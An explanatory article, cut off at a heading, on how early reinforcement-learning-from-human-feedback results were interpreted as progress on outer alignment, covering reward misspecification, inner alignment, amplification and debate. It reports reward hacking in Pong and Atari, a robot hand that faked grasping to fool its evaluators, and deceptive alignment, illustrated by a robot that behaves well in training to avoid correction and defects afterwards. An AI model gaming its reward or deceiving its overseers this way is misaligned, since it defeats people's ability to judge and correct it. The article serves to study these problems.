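# How early human-feedback training results were read as progress on outer alignment

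## What outer alignment means and why human feedback bears on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to maximize a reward that a second network has learned from people's judgments. OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up to modern neural networks in 2017, training them on simulated robots and Atari video games. OpenAI later used it to train models to summarize text (2020) and to train InstructGPT, a language model, to follow written instructions (2022).

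Researchers often divide AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, into two parts. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective that would have good results if a system optimized it. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective and not some other goal that scored well in training. Human feedback bears most directly on outer alignment because the objective comes from people's choices instead of a formula that an engineer wrote. Researchers disagree about how far this goes toward solving outer alignment.

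### Writing the reward down

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total reward. Designers supply the reward function, a rule that scores what happens. Training finds a policy that scores well on this function. The policy maps what the system has observed so far to what it does next.

Some tasks come with a usable reward, such as the score in an Atari game. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker can provide the reward. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that passing the check is then the same as having a valid proof. A reward is harder to define for household chores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table. Its reward must be a function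 of its sensor readings, but no sensor measures whether the table is clean.

Suppose an engineer trains a robot to clean a table and awards a point for every second in which a camera shows no crumbs, cups or stains. A policy that wipes the table scores well, but so does one that throws a cloth over the mess or turns the camera to the wall. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described similar tricks for an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might disable its own vision or cover messes with opaque material. These are examples of reward misspecification, in which the reward gives high scores to behavior its designers do not want. The engineer can subtract points for covering the mess, breaking cups or leaving crumbs on the floor, but the list of unwanted behaviors has no obvious end.

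Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. Misspecification is therefore a matter of degree, and a method can greatly reduce it without removing it. The problem affects language models as well as robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists it among the basic gaps in the science. Developers may train a model to predict the next word when they want a product that gives accurate and helpful information, and the two aims only partly overlap.

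### The maze and the green arrow

A system trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this with a maze example in a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. Designers train a system on small mazes and reward it for reaching the exit, which is what they want it to do. A green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The designers then put the system in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere else.

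The system may get lost, find the exit as intended, or find its way through the larger maze to the arrow. In the last case, it has kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers now call goal misgeneralization. The reward was not at fault, but reaching the exit and reaching the arrow earned the same points in every training maze, so the scores didn't favor either goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had put an earlier version of the example in symbols. All the doors in its maze are red during training. The intended reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, while a rival function gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise. The two functions give the same rewards on all the training data but different rewards for reaching a blue door.

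The maze and table examples differ in what a perfect maximizer of the reward would do. With the camera reward, it might well throw the cloth over the mess, so the reward itself is bad. With the maze reward, it would walk to the exit, so the reward is fine and training has failed to produce a system that pursues it. Hubinger (2020) used this distinction to define outer alignment in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, has aims that people would not judge bad when carried out without mistakes.

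Outer alignment is a demanding standard because it concerns behavior at the optimum, which no real training run reaches. Good behavior from a moderately trained policy therefore cannot by itself show that an objective is outer aligned. Even a system that is both outer and inner aligned may do harm through incompetence, so Hubinger's scheme also requires that the system's abilities hold up outside training.

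Researchers still disagree about where the boundaries lie. The 2019 paper used "inner alignment" only for trained systems that run a search for whatever best serves some internal goal. Other researchers use the term for any system whose skills carry over to new situations when its apparent goal does not. This wider sense is easier to apply to systems trained on human feedback because it doesn't require knowing what goes on inside them. Alex Turner rejected the strategy of perfecting an objective and then getting an AI to care about nothing else. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he argued that each step introduces a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

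### Letting people judge instead

RLHF leaves the reward function unwritten and has a network learn one, in a loop of three steps.

1. People compare outputs. A person sees two samples of the system's behavior, say two short video clips or two summaries of the same article, and picks the better one.
2. A model learns to predict their choices. This network, the reward model, gives each sample a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted odds. In the 2017 version, equal scores mean a 50 percent chance for each sample, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent for the one ahead. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.
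3. The system trains on the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes over, with the reward model's output in place of a hand-written reward.

In the 2017 experiments the three steps ran side by side, so that people went on judging fresh clips as the behavior changed.

If outer alignment is hard because people cannot write down what they want, learning from human feedback looks like a direct answer, because it no longer asks them to. Almost anybody can look at two tables and point to the cleaner one, even though nobody can write the formula for a clean table. Someone who watches the robot throw a cloth over the mess will pick the other clip, and the reward model can learn that covering is worse than wiping without anyone having thought of cloths beforehand. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate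 it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), gave the aim as removing "the need for humans to write goal functions".

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote that the answer depends on whether machine learning can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and whether judging an outcome is easier than producing the behavior for many tasks. They also separated learning what to achieve (the "What?") from learning how to achieve it (the "How?"). This is close to the division into outer and inner alignment but not the same, because "How?" is largely a question of skill, and the system in the maze had plenty of skill. They noted that the separation lets researchers examine the reward model's alignment apart from the policy's.

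The reward model learns what people choose, and people choose based on what they can see. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward was still misspecified, but the error came from what the evaluator could see rather than from a formula an engineer had written. OpenAI fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but the fix depended on someone noticing the problem.

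### The vocabulary dates from 2019

The researchers who published this work in 2017 could not have called it progress on "outer alignment" in the current sense, because the term appeared two years later, but the idea is older. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described a wrong objective whose maximization does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", which is very close to the test Hubinger later made into a definition. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote of misalignment between people's values and their systems' objectives, and said that successfully communicating the actual objectives would be a significant step toward addressing such concerns. In 2018, Leike and colleagues wrote of "specification problems".

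In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" together, calling outer alignment "the traditional problem". Hubinger later described the paper on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an attempt to define these terms. Calling the 2017 result progress on outer alignment therefore applies a later term to it. The description may be fair, since the authors plainly had that kind of problem in mind, but it risks leading readers to bring inner alignment into their account of the 2017 work as well. Before 2019, people had already worried, under the name "optimization daemons", that training might produce a system with a goal of its own. The concern set out in the 2017 paper, however, was how to communicate objectives, and any ranking of the two problems by difficulty has to come from a later reader.

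The terminology has kept shifting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats "goal misspecification" as another name for an outer alignment failure, and notes that a system can suffer from misspecification and misgeneralization at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "specification gaming" for what happens when the specification is flawed, and traces goal misgeneralization to a specification that is consistent with several goals. On that account, the maze designers did make a specification mistake, because they never supplied a maze in which the arrow and the exit were in different places. Researchers who agree on all the facts of a case can therefore still classify it differently.

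### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Human feedback made progress on outer alignment" can mean at least four things. The names below are only for convenience, and the sample sentences are invented.

- *The feasibility claim* is that training on scarce human judgments works at practical cost. "Five hours of comparing clips was enough to teach the robot to wipe a table."
- *The adequacy claim* is that the learned reward tracks what evaluators want, on the tasks and at the optimization strength tested. "In our trials, the tables that the reward model scored highest were the ones people judged cleanest."
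- *The comparative claim* is that outer alignment is easier than inner alignment. "Getting 'clean' into the reward will be less trouble than making sure the robot really pursues it."
- *The solution claim* is that the learned reward would stay good when optimized by systems more capable than their evaluators. "Hand the same reward to a robot far cleverer than its judges, and we will still like the result."

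Of the four claims, only the solution claim means that human feedback solves outer alignment, and it does not follow from the other three, even taken together. Suppose contractors spend five hours comparing clips of a table-cleaning robot, and the reward model learns to score clean tables highly. It scores a picture even higher if glare has washed out every stain, because the comparisons included no such picture. The robot under test never works out how to move the desk lamp, so in thousands of trials the tables the model scores highest are the ones people call cleanest. The feasibility and adequacy claims are both true of this robot. Suppose the comparative claim is true as well, because making a robot pursue a given reward is harder than learning this one from feedback. The solution claim is still false, because a robot that can plan would point the lamp at the camera and get more reward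 than any clean table could bring.

Continuing to collect human feedback during training can correct errors that evaluators are able to notice. For example, people who see the lamp glare in new clips will mark it down. But the claim that human feedback solves outer alignment is about systems more capable than their evaluators, whose errors people may not notice. If a robot spread bacteria with a dirty cloth, the table would still look perfect in every clip, and more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

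A successful experiment tests the reward only on behavior that the trained system happened to find. It can therefore show that the reward was adequate, but not that outer alignment is solved, though it is easy to mistake the first for the second. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the true objective. They give the example of optimized code that passes every supplied test but fails on an untested input. Ngo and colleagues grant that human feedback helps to avoid "the most obvious misspecifications" but add that systems can still game it, as language models did when they produced text that the reward model scored very highly and human raters scored badly.

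Outer alignment could be easier than inner alignment and still be hard. Someone who gives outer alignment a one-in-five chance of being solved in time, and inner alignment one in twenty, thinks outer alignment is easier but expects both to remain unsolved.

In 2018, before the vocabulary existed, Leike and colleagues expressed a hope close to the solution claim: that reward modeling would solve all design specification problems. They argued that if aligned behavior is possible at all, then some reward function has that behavior as its optimum. This argument does not establish that human comparisons would lead a reward model to that function, and they did not claim that it did. They warned that success was not guaranteed, and that any method that failed to scale with the systems it trained could only be a stopgap.

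## 2017: agents trained from human comparisons, and what the authors claimed

In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human feedback to train agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Researchers had been training systems on human ratings and rankings for years, but on simpler problems. The closest earlier work used robots with four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and rewards built from hand-coded features. The 2017 tasks either had dozens of degrees of freedom or gave the agent only the pixels of a game screen as input. A later survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), credits the 2017 paper with popularizing the method, which is now standard among developers.

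### From a pair of clips to a reward

In the 2017 version, the policy trains, people compare clips, and the reward model learns from their choices. These three processes run asynchronously, so none waits for the others to finish.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors did most of this work and took three to five seconds on an average pair.

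The reward model gives each step of a clip a number. To predict the person's choice, it adds these numbers up over each clip, giving totals R1 and R2, and applies this formula:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise choices into scores. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

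Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 2.0 and the second a total of 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) is about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The authors also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. A random answer favors the first clip half the time, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71.

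Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is 0.35. If the person picks the second, the loss is 1.23, and training shifts the two totals more strongly, in the opposite direction. The assumption about random answers matters most when the model is very confident. If the totals differ by ten points and the person hits the wrong arrow key, the loss is 10 under the plain formula, so a single mistake could change the reward model a lot. With random answers included, the loss can't go much above 3.

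The policy's reward was the average over an ensemble, usually of three such networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. To choose which comparisons to request, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most, since those answers should be the most informative. The authors called this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

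The researchers also tried other kinds of feedback. People gave consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores. Even when exact reward totals were available, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than fitting it to those totals, though neither method was consistently better in Atari. Clips were also much more useful than single frames, because people need some time to understand even a short scene.

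### Eight robotics tasks and seven games

For their main tests, the authors chose tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the agents trained on comparisons, so they could measure how much true reward those agents earned. They compared agents trained on human judgments with agents trained on those of a synthetic judge, a program that always preferred the clip that had earned more true reward, and with agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

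They also removed hints that would have revealed the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. The standard robotics simulations end an episode when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about what to avoid, so the authors replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

Agents trained on 700 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to judge, nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robotics tasks. Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those that received the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success later. In the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to walk, agents trained on human feedback clearly outperformed those trained on synthetic feedback. The authors had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot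 stood upright, which worked better than the bonus for staying upright that engineers had written into the original reward.

The results from human feedback rest on little data. Each comes from a single training run, while the robot results from synthetic feedback are averages of five. An author, rather than an outside contractor, labeled two of the eight tasks.

Atari was harder. People made about 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results varied widely:

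- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels got near that level more slowly. With human labels, the Qbert agent never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
- In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, agents with synthetic labels improved a good deal but never caught up.
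- In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback did better than the standard algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely manages to pass another car, but people rewarded any progress toward passing one.

In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the weak results more bluntly, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

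The authors then turned to goals that had no reward function. A one-legged simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars, although changes in the background confused it. The authors supplied this feedback themselves and judged the results by watching the agents. OpenAI reported that its researchers had also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the robot trained on it did backflips, but much less elegantly than the one trained from comparisons.

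The main result was how little human time the training needed. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second, and people compared clips that add up to about five of those hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of work and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A day of computing for the same run cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, they concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

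### Endless Pong rallies and a faked grasp

The best-known failure in the paper came from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The authors trained the reward model only on comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

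An agent that has just started playing gets into different situations from a practiced one, so early comparisons cover only part of what matters in the game. The reward model in these runs had captured part of the true reward, and the agent maximized that part. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking. In their explanation, the reward model has to estimate the reward for situations that nobody has judged, and when it overestimates, the agent learns to seek them out.

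The labels in the ablation came from the synthetic judge, which always chose the clip with more true reward, so human error cannot explain the endless volleys. The 5,000 comparisons were correct but came from the wrong stage of training.

OpenAI's post of June 13, 2017, but not the paper, describes a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Unlike the Pong agent, the hand failed because the evaluators were wrong. More comparisons fixed the Pong agent in the full method, but they would have made the hand worse, because every comparison that favored a convincing fake trained the reward model to reward faking.

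OpenAI wrote that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct", and that in some domains agents could learn policies that trick their evaluators.

### What the authors said they had shown

Christiano and colleagues gave misaligned objectives as one motive for the work, alongside the simpler one that many useful tasks have no reward function. Their remark that communicating objectives successfully would be "a significant step" is conditional and appears in the introduction, before any results. They never went on to claim that they had taken that step.

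The authors concluded that they had provided "the first evidence that these techniques can be economically scaled up" to the best reinforcement learning systems of the time, and they called this a step toward practical applications. Their experiments support this feasibility claim well for the kind of task they tested. Those tasks were easy to judge, however. A person can usually tell within two seconds whether a robot is moving to the right. The authors did not test work that takes an hour to assess, where the same number of comparisons would take far more human time.

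They also made the adequacy claim, in a limited form. Agents that maximized the learned reward did well by the true reward on most tasks, which is direct evidence that the learned reward tracked the goal. They stated the claim most boldly in the introduction, where they wrote that collecting feedback throughout training prevents the system from "exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function". The Pong experiment supports this for errors that an evaluator can recognize, but the robot hand is a counterexample for errors that an evaluator misses.

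The tests were also easier than the problem that motivated them in at least two ways. First, the contractors received written instructions describing the known goal, such as getting the ball past the opponent's paddle in Pong. The experiment therefore tested whether a reward model could learn, from people's choices, a goal that somebody could already state. Second, the original robotics rewards included a penalty for large torques, which strain the joints, and the authors removed it because evaluators cannot see torque in a video. That was reasonable in an experiment about learning from what people see, but it removed the one part of the goal that evaluators could not see, and outer alignment looks hardest for such parts.

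The success was also limited to the full method, in which new comparisons kept correcting the reward model as the agent changed. When the authors froze the reward model early, it became a bad objective. The paper does not test whether a finished reward model could safely train a new agent from scratch. The closest experiment is the Pong ablation, in which the objective failed. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment concerns a fixed objective, so it is hard to apply to these results.

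The authors wrote nothing about whether pursuing the right goal is easier or harder than specifying it, and their results are not evidence either way. They tested the agents in the same simulators where they had trained them, so an agent that had learned a substitute goal, like the maze system that went to the green arrow, would have scored just as well.

The paper comes closest to claiming a solution in its last sentence, which expresses a hope about where the research might lead. The authors wrote that in the long run it would be desirable to make learning from human preferences no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

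### Reactions in 2017 and 2018

Written reactions from the first eighteen months are few, and most are short. In their own posts, the labs claimed a little more than the paper did. OpenAI opened with safety and wrote that techniques like this one "are a step towards safe AI systems capable of learning human-centric goals", dropping the "if" from the paper's introduction. Leike and colleagues wrote of "critical first steps" toward systems that non-experts can teach with little feedback. They also wrote that the method lets a human "spot and correct any undesired behaviours". Taken literally, this is more than the evidence supports, since OpenAI published the robot hand example a day later. But both labs described failures plainly, and neither suggested that it had solved the problem of specifying goals.

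Journalists' accounts varied more. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) stayed close to what the authors claimed. It reported that co-author Dario Amodei of OpenAI said the results were limited to very simple environments, though the method might help with tasks such as driving, writing or technical support. It added that tasks like cooking a meal would need more feedback and might become expensive.

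Engadget (2017) presented the work as an effort to head off a robot uprising and ended with the hope that such collaborations could stop machines from becoming smart enough to destroy humanity. The paper's authors had not claimed this, and nothing in their experiments bears on it. The same article called human feedback much too time-consuming to be widely applicable. That is a fair doubt about harder tasks, but on the tasks tested the authors had found nearly the opposite, and this was the best-supported claim in the paper.

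In October 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* ran an op-ed by Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, also of OpenAI, under the headline *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (2017). A blurb published with it said people could create AI that poses no threat to humanity by "teaching it to work with humans", and gave the OpenAI and DeepMind training method as the example. Newspapers usually write headlines and blurbs themselves, so these lines are weak evidence of what the two researchers believed. In December, Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017) likewise said that putting human judgment into training would keep algorithms from getting out of hand.

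Some readers closer to the research also speculated about wider uses. The notice for a seminar by Jessica Yung at the University of Cambridge in November 2017 said that the authors had used the method only for physical behaviors, "but one can imagine that it could apply to learning moral values as well". This went further than the authors did, though it was clearly worded as speculation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had long worked on the risks of advanced AI, mentioned the result without assessing it. *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), reposted by the Future of Life Institute, lists it in one line among its news links.

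In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents on a mixture of human comparisons and expert demonstrations. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, summarized their paper in the Alignment Newsletter and noted that reward hacking could again occur when the reward model stopped learning while the policy kept learning. The problem seen in Pong was evidently not specific to that game.

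The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, from late 2018, summarizes Christiano's post *An unaligned benchmark*, which considers what might happen if somebody scaled up the 2017 approach. Christiano imagines a system that learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, learns a reward from human comparisons, and then searches ahead for the plans that score best, much as the Go program AlphaGo searched for moves. With sufficiently powerful neural networks, such a system could outperform people, but Shah writes in his summary that it "would not be aligned".

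The post gives two reasons. First, the system would be optimizing for outcomes that people think are good, and it might achieve this without the outcomes being good, as the robot hand did. Second, as the system gained more control over its surroundings, its search could reach situations unlike any that people had judged, including some that the reward model scored highly by accident, which would repeat the Pong failure with more at stake. Both problems are faults in the learned reward and could occur even if the system had no hidden goal of its own. So by 2018 the human feedback paper's first author was using a stronger version of the paper's method as an example of a system that would fail at outer alignment, and as a standard of performance that a safer design would have to match.

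As a remedy, Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which people judge difficult work with the help of AI systems they have already trained. In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah listed learning from human comparisons among several ways of getting AI systems to do what people want. He thought more research might make such an approach work, but that open problems showed the existing algorithms were insufficient.

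## 2018 to 2020: why some researchers came to see the inner problem as the larger one

In November 2018 Leike and colleagues described how they hoped to extend learned rewards beyond robots and video games, and they expected much of the trouble to come from the reward itself. By July 2020 Hubinger was telling an interviewer that outer alignment had good candidate solutions and inner alignment had none. This change of view came from theoretical arguments about how training might go wrong and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Hardly any experiments bore on it.

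### Rewards for work that people cannot judge alone

Some work is too technical, too large or too slow in its effects for a person to judge. Leike and colleagues gave as examples machine code, a corporate network and a new gene released into an ecosystem. For such work they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which the user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to judge without help. That agent then helps the user judge a second agent's work, the second helps with a third, and so on.

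Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. The user would have to read a whole book to give one judgment. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistants with ordinary human feedback.

The user has to split up the judging without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the book copies an existing one, nothing discourages the writing agent from copying. Errors might also build up, since inaccurate summaries lead to bad judgments of the writing agent, and that agent may in turn help to judge a harder task. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would grow or die away. They thought that if the errors stayed small, one could argue by induction that the whole chain was aligned,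 as mathematicians prove statements about all the natural numbers.

They listed five obstacles:

- *Amount of feedback.* People may not be able to afford enough judgments to teach the right reward.
- *Feedback distribution.* The reward model may be wrong about situations unlike those that people have judged.
- *Reward hacking.* The agent may exploit errors in the reward model, or interfere with the process that computes the reward.
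- *Unacceptable outcomes.* Some mistakes are too costly to make even once, so the agent has to learn to avoid them without trying them.
- *The reward-result gap.* The agent may behave as if it had a different reward from the one it received.

They described the first kind of reward hacking as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They also cited the 2017 experiments among a few signs that developers could avoid it in practice, reading them as support for the adequacy claim. But they reprinted a result from Ibarz's 2018 Atari work, from a test missing from the 2017 paper. Ibarz's team froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The score the reward model gave the agent rose while its real game score collapsed.

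The last obstacle is the closest to inner alignment. Leike and colleagues attributed it to familiar training problems, such as infrequent rewards, too little exploration, poorly chosen settings and unfamiliar inputs. Most of these problems make an agent fall short of its goal, and the researchers said little about agents that competently pursue a different goal.

### How a good objective can produce a different goal

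In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues presented inner misalignment as one kind of reward-result gap, with a more worrying cause. The cause would be a trained network that runs its own search for whatever scores best on an internal objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Two choices then take place, one inside the other:

θ\* = the θ that maximizes E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

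Training sets the network's parameters, θ, and the network selects its behavior, π. O_base is the objective the designers chose, and O_mesa is the one inside the network. O_base depends on the network's behavior but not directly on O_mesa, so training does not rule out any internal objective that leads to good behavior on the training data.

Why would a network search at all, when it could just learn good habits? The authors offered a toy model. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, and the environment contains N situations that each need their own policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits. Training divides what is left among the N situations, so each situation gets

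(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses up 10 of it. With 5 situations, x bits of search give a total of 200 − x, so any search lowers the total. With 20 situations the total is 50 + x/2, so the best design has as much search as the budget allows. The model is crude, as the authors acknowledged, but it gives a reason to expect more searching as tasks become more varied.

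The internal objective may then differ from the intended one because the training data fit both, as in the maze. Hubinger and colleagues added that the wrong objective may take less computation to pursue. They compared this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who avoid pain. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the odds of reproducing twenty years later. Similarly, a cleaning robot might learn the objective of filling its vacuum cleaner with dust, because this is easy to track and usually means the floor is clean. It would clean well until it detected the soil in a potted plant, which it could vacuum up to meet its objective without cleaning the floor.

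More varied training could expose such a robot. The authors worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different goal behaves well in training because it expects this to serve that goal later. In their example, a robot plays five rounds on a small grid. The designers want it to reach corner A, but it wants to reach corner B, and training can change its goal only after the first two rounds. If it heads for B at once, training corrects it and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. The robot has to care about later rounds, understand what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of correction to end. If these conditions hold, improving the reward cannot help, because the robot already earns a perfect score in training.

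"Risks from Learned Optimization" neither showed nor claimed that inner alignment was the harder problem. Its authors called the work speculative, reported no experiments, and wrote that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Their conclusion compares the "relative difficulties" of aligning mesa-optimizers and preventing them from arising, not those of inner and outer alignment. If prevention worked, they thought, parts of the outer problem might also go away, since a system that runs no search may never push a flawed objective to a harmful extreme. If mesa-optimizers were likely and hard to prevent, both problems would need solving.

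### "The biggest problem"

A year later, in the Future of Life Institute interview of July 1, 2020, Hubinger ranked the two problems for "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built by scaling up existing machine learning methods. He said that many people at MIRI, where he then worked, saw inner alignment as the main obstacle for this kind of AI. He agreed, saying "I think that this is the biggest problem", but he was more hopeful than they were that somebody could solve it. He said he was not speaking for MIRI, so the interview is only second-hand evidence of his colleagues' views.

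His main reason was that researchers had, in his view, made "significant progress" on outer alignment and had strong candidate solutions, while they had no good candidates for inner alignment. He still considered outer alignment a concern. His version of the comparative claim concerns how much work was left in 2020, so it would hold even if outer alignment had been the harder problem to begin with. It would fail if the candidate solutions turned out not to work.

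Hubinger also thought that deceptive alignment might be the default result of training advanced systems. As a model learns more about the world, it will probably learn what goal its training rewards. It could then share that goal, defer to its best understanding of the goal, or act on that understanding only to avoid being changed. Hubinger argued that the first two require training to find exactly the right goal, or an exact pointer to it, while almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to do the third. There are therefore many more deceptive systems than aligned ones for training to find.

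He called all of this speculation. The 2019 paper had also described a disadvantage of deception: a deceptive system must spend effort looking for chances to defect, while an honest one can put that effort into the task. Training that rewards speed would favor the honest system, though nobody knew by how much.

### Why amplification seemed to ease the outer problem

The optimism about outer alignment came from two proposals for scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work too hard to judge unaided. Hubinger put more weight on Christiano's iterated amplification, which relies on splitting hard questions into parts.

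Leike and colleagues illustrated this kind of reasoning by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. One can instead ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If the answers are 6 million people, two pineapples and one week, there are about 230,000 pineapples in the country at any time.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger described a version called imitative amplification. A person answers questions with help from a model, and training teaches the model to imitate the answers the two produce together. The new model can do alone what took a person and several calls to the old model. The person then works with the new model, and the cycle repeats.

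With perfect training, the model would imitate what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". This is an imaginary tree of people in which each person can ask others questions, and they can do the same. If each person asks three questions, there are 59,049 people ten levels below the top.

With a learned reward, the optimum that matters for outer alignment is whatever the reward model scores highest, which may be something no person has ever seen or judged. The optimum for imitative amplification is instead a very large organization of people, arranged as a tree. Designers could leave questions about human values to the tree instead of defining those values in advance. They would only need to decide whether they trusted it, and they could choose and train the people in it.

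That does simplify the problem, but organizations of well-meaning people still make terrible decisions. Hubinger acknowledged that people in the tree might follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose. Some questions may also be impossible to split into parts, which would make the system less useful. The system matches HCH only with unlimited data, model size and training time. A real model might imitate the tree well on its training questions but do something else on others, which is the inner problem again.

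### Debate and Hubinger's doubts about it

The other proposal, debate, came from Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI. Developers train a model to win arguments against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. The two copies take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which copy's statements were more true and useful.

Suppose one debater says that Denmark holds 2 million pineapples. The other can point out that this would require two months of storage. The judge then has to settle only one fact about fruit, not the whole calculation. The hope is that an equally capable opponent will make lies harder to defend than the truth. If so, honesty is the best way to win, and winning is a good objective even for a system far more capable than the judge.

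By mid-2020 the support for this was mostly theoretical. In a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, debaters had improved the accuracy of a classifier that could see only a few pixels. Researchers had also proved that arbitrarily strong debaters that can cross-examine earlier versions of each other can convince a judge with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a very large class. Hubinger used this theorem as evidence of how capable a debate system might be, but it does not show that human judges will side with the truth.

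In the interview he named debate alongside amplification as a source of progress, but he later called debate "more questionable" from an outer alignment perspective. The tree in amplification consists of people, whose behavior is at least familiar. The end point of debate is whatever a person believes after hearing the best arguments on each side, and nobody knows whether that belief would be true. Some persuasive falsehoods might survive every rebuttal. Hubinger added in the overview that a true position may be harder to defend because its argument has more parts.

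Debate also needs more human verdicts than anyone could probably collect. Hubinger suggested that developers could train a model to predict the verdicts and then train the debaters against it, though he warned that this might create its own safety problems. The predictor would in effect be a reward model, and debaters could learn to exploit it as the Atari agents exploited the frozen one.

### How the overview rated learned rewards

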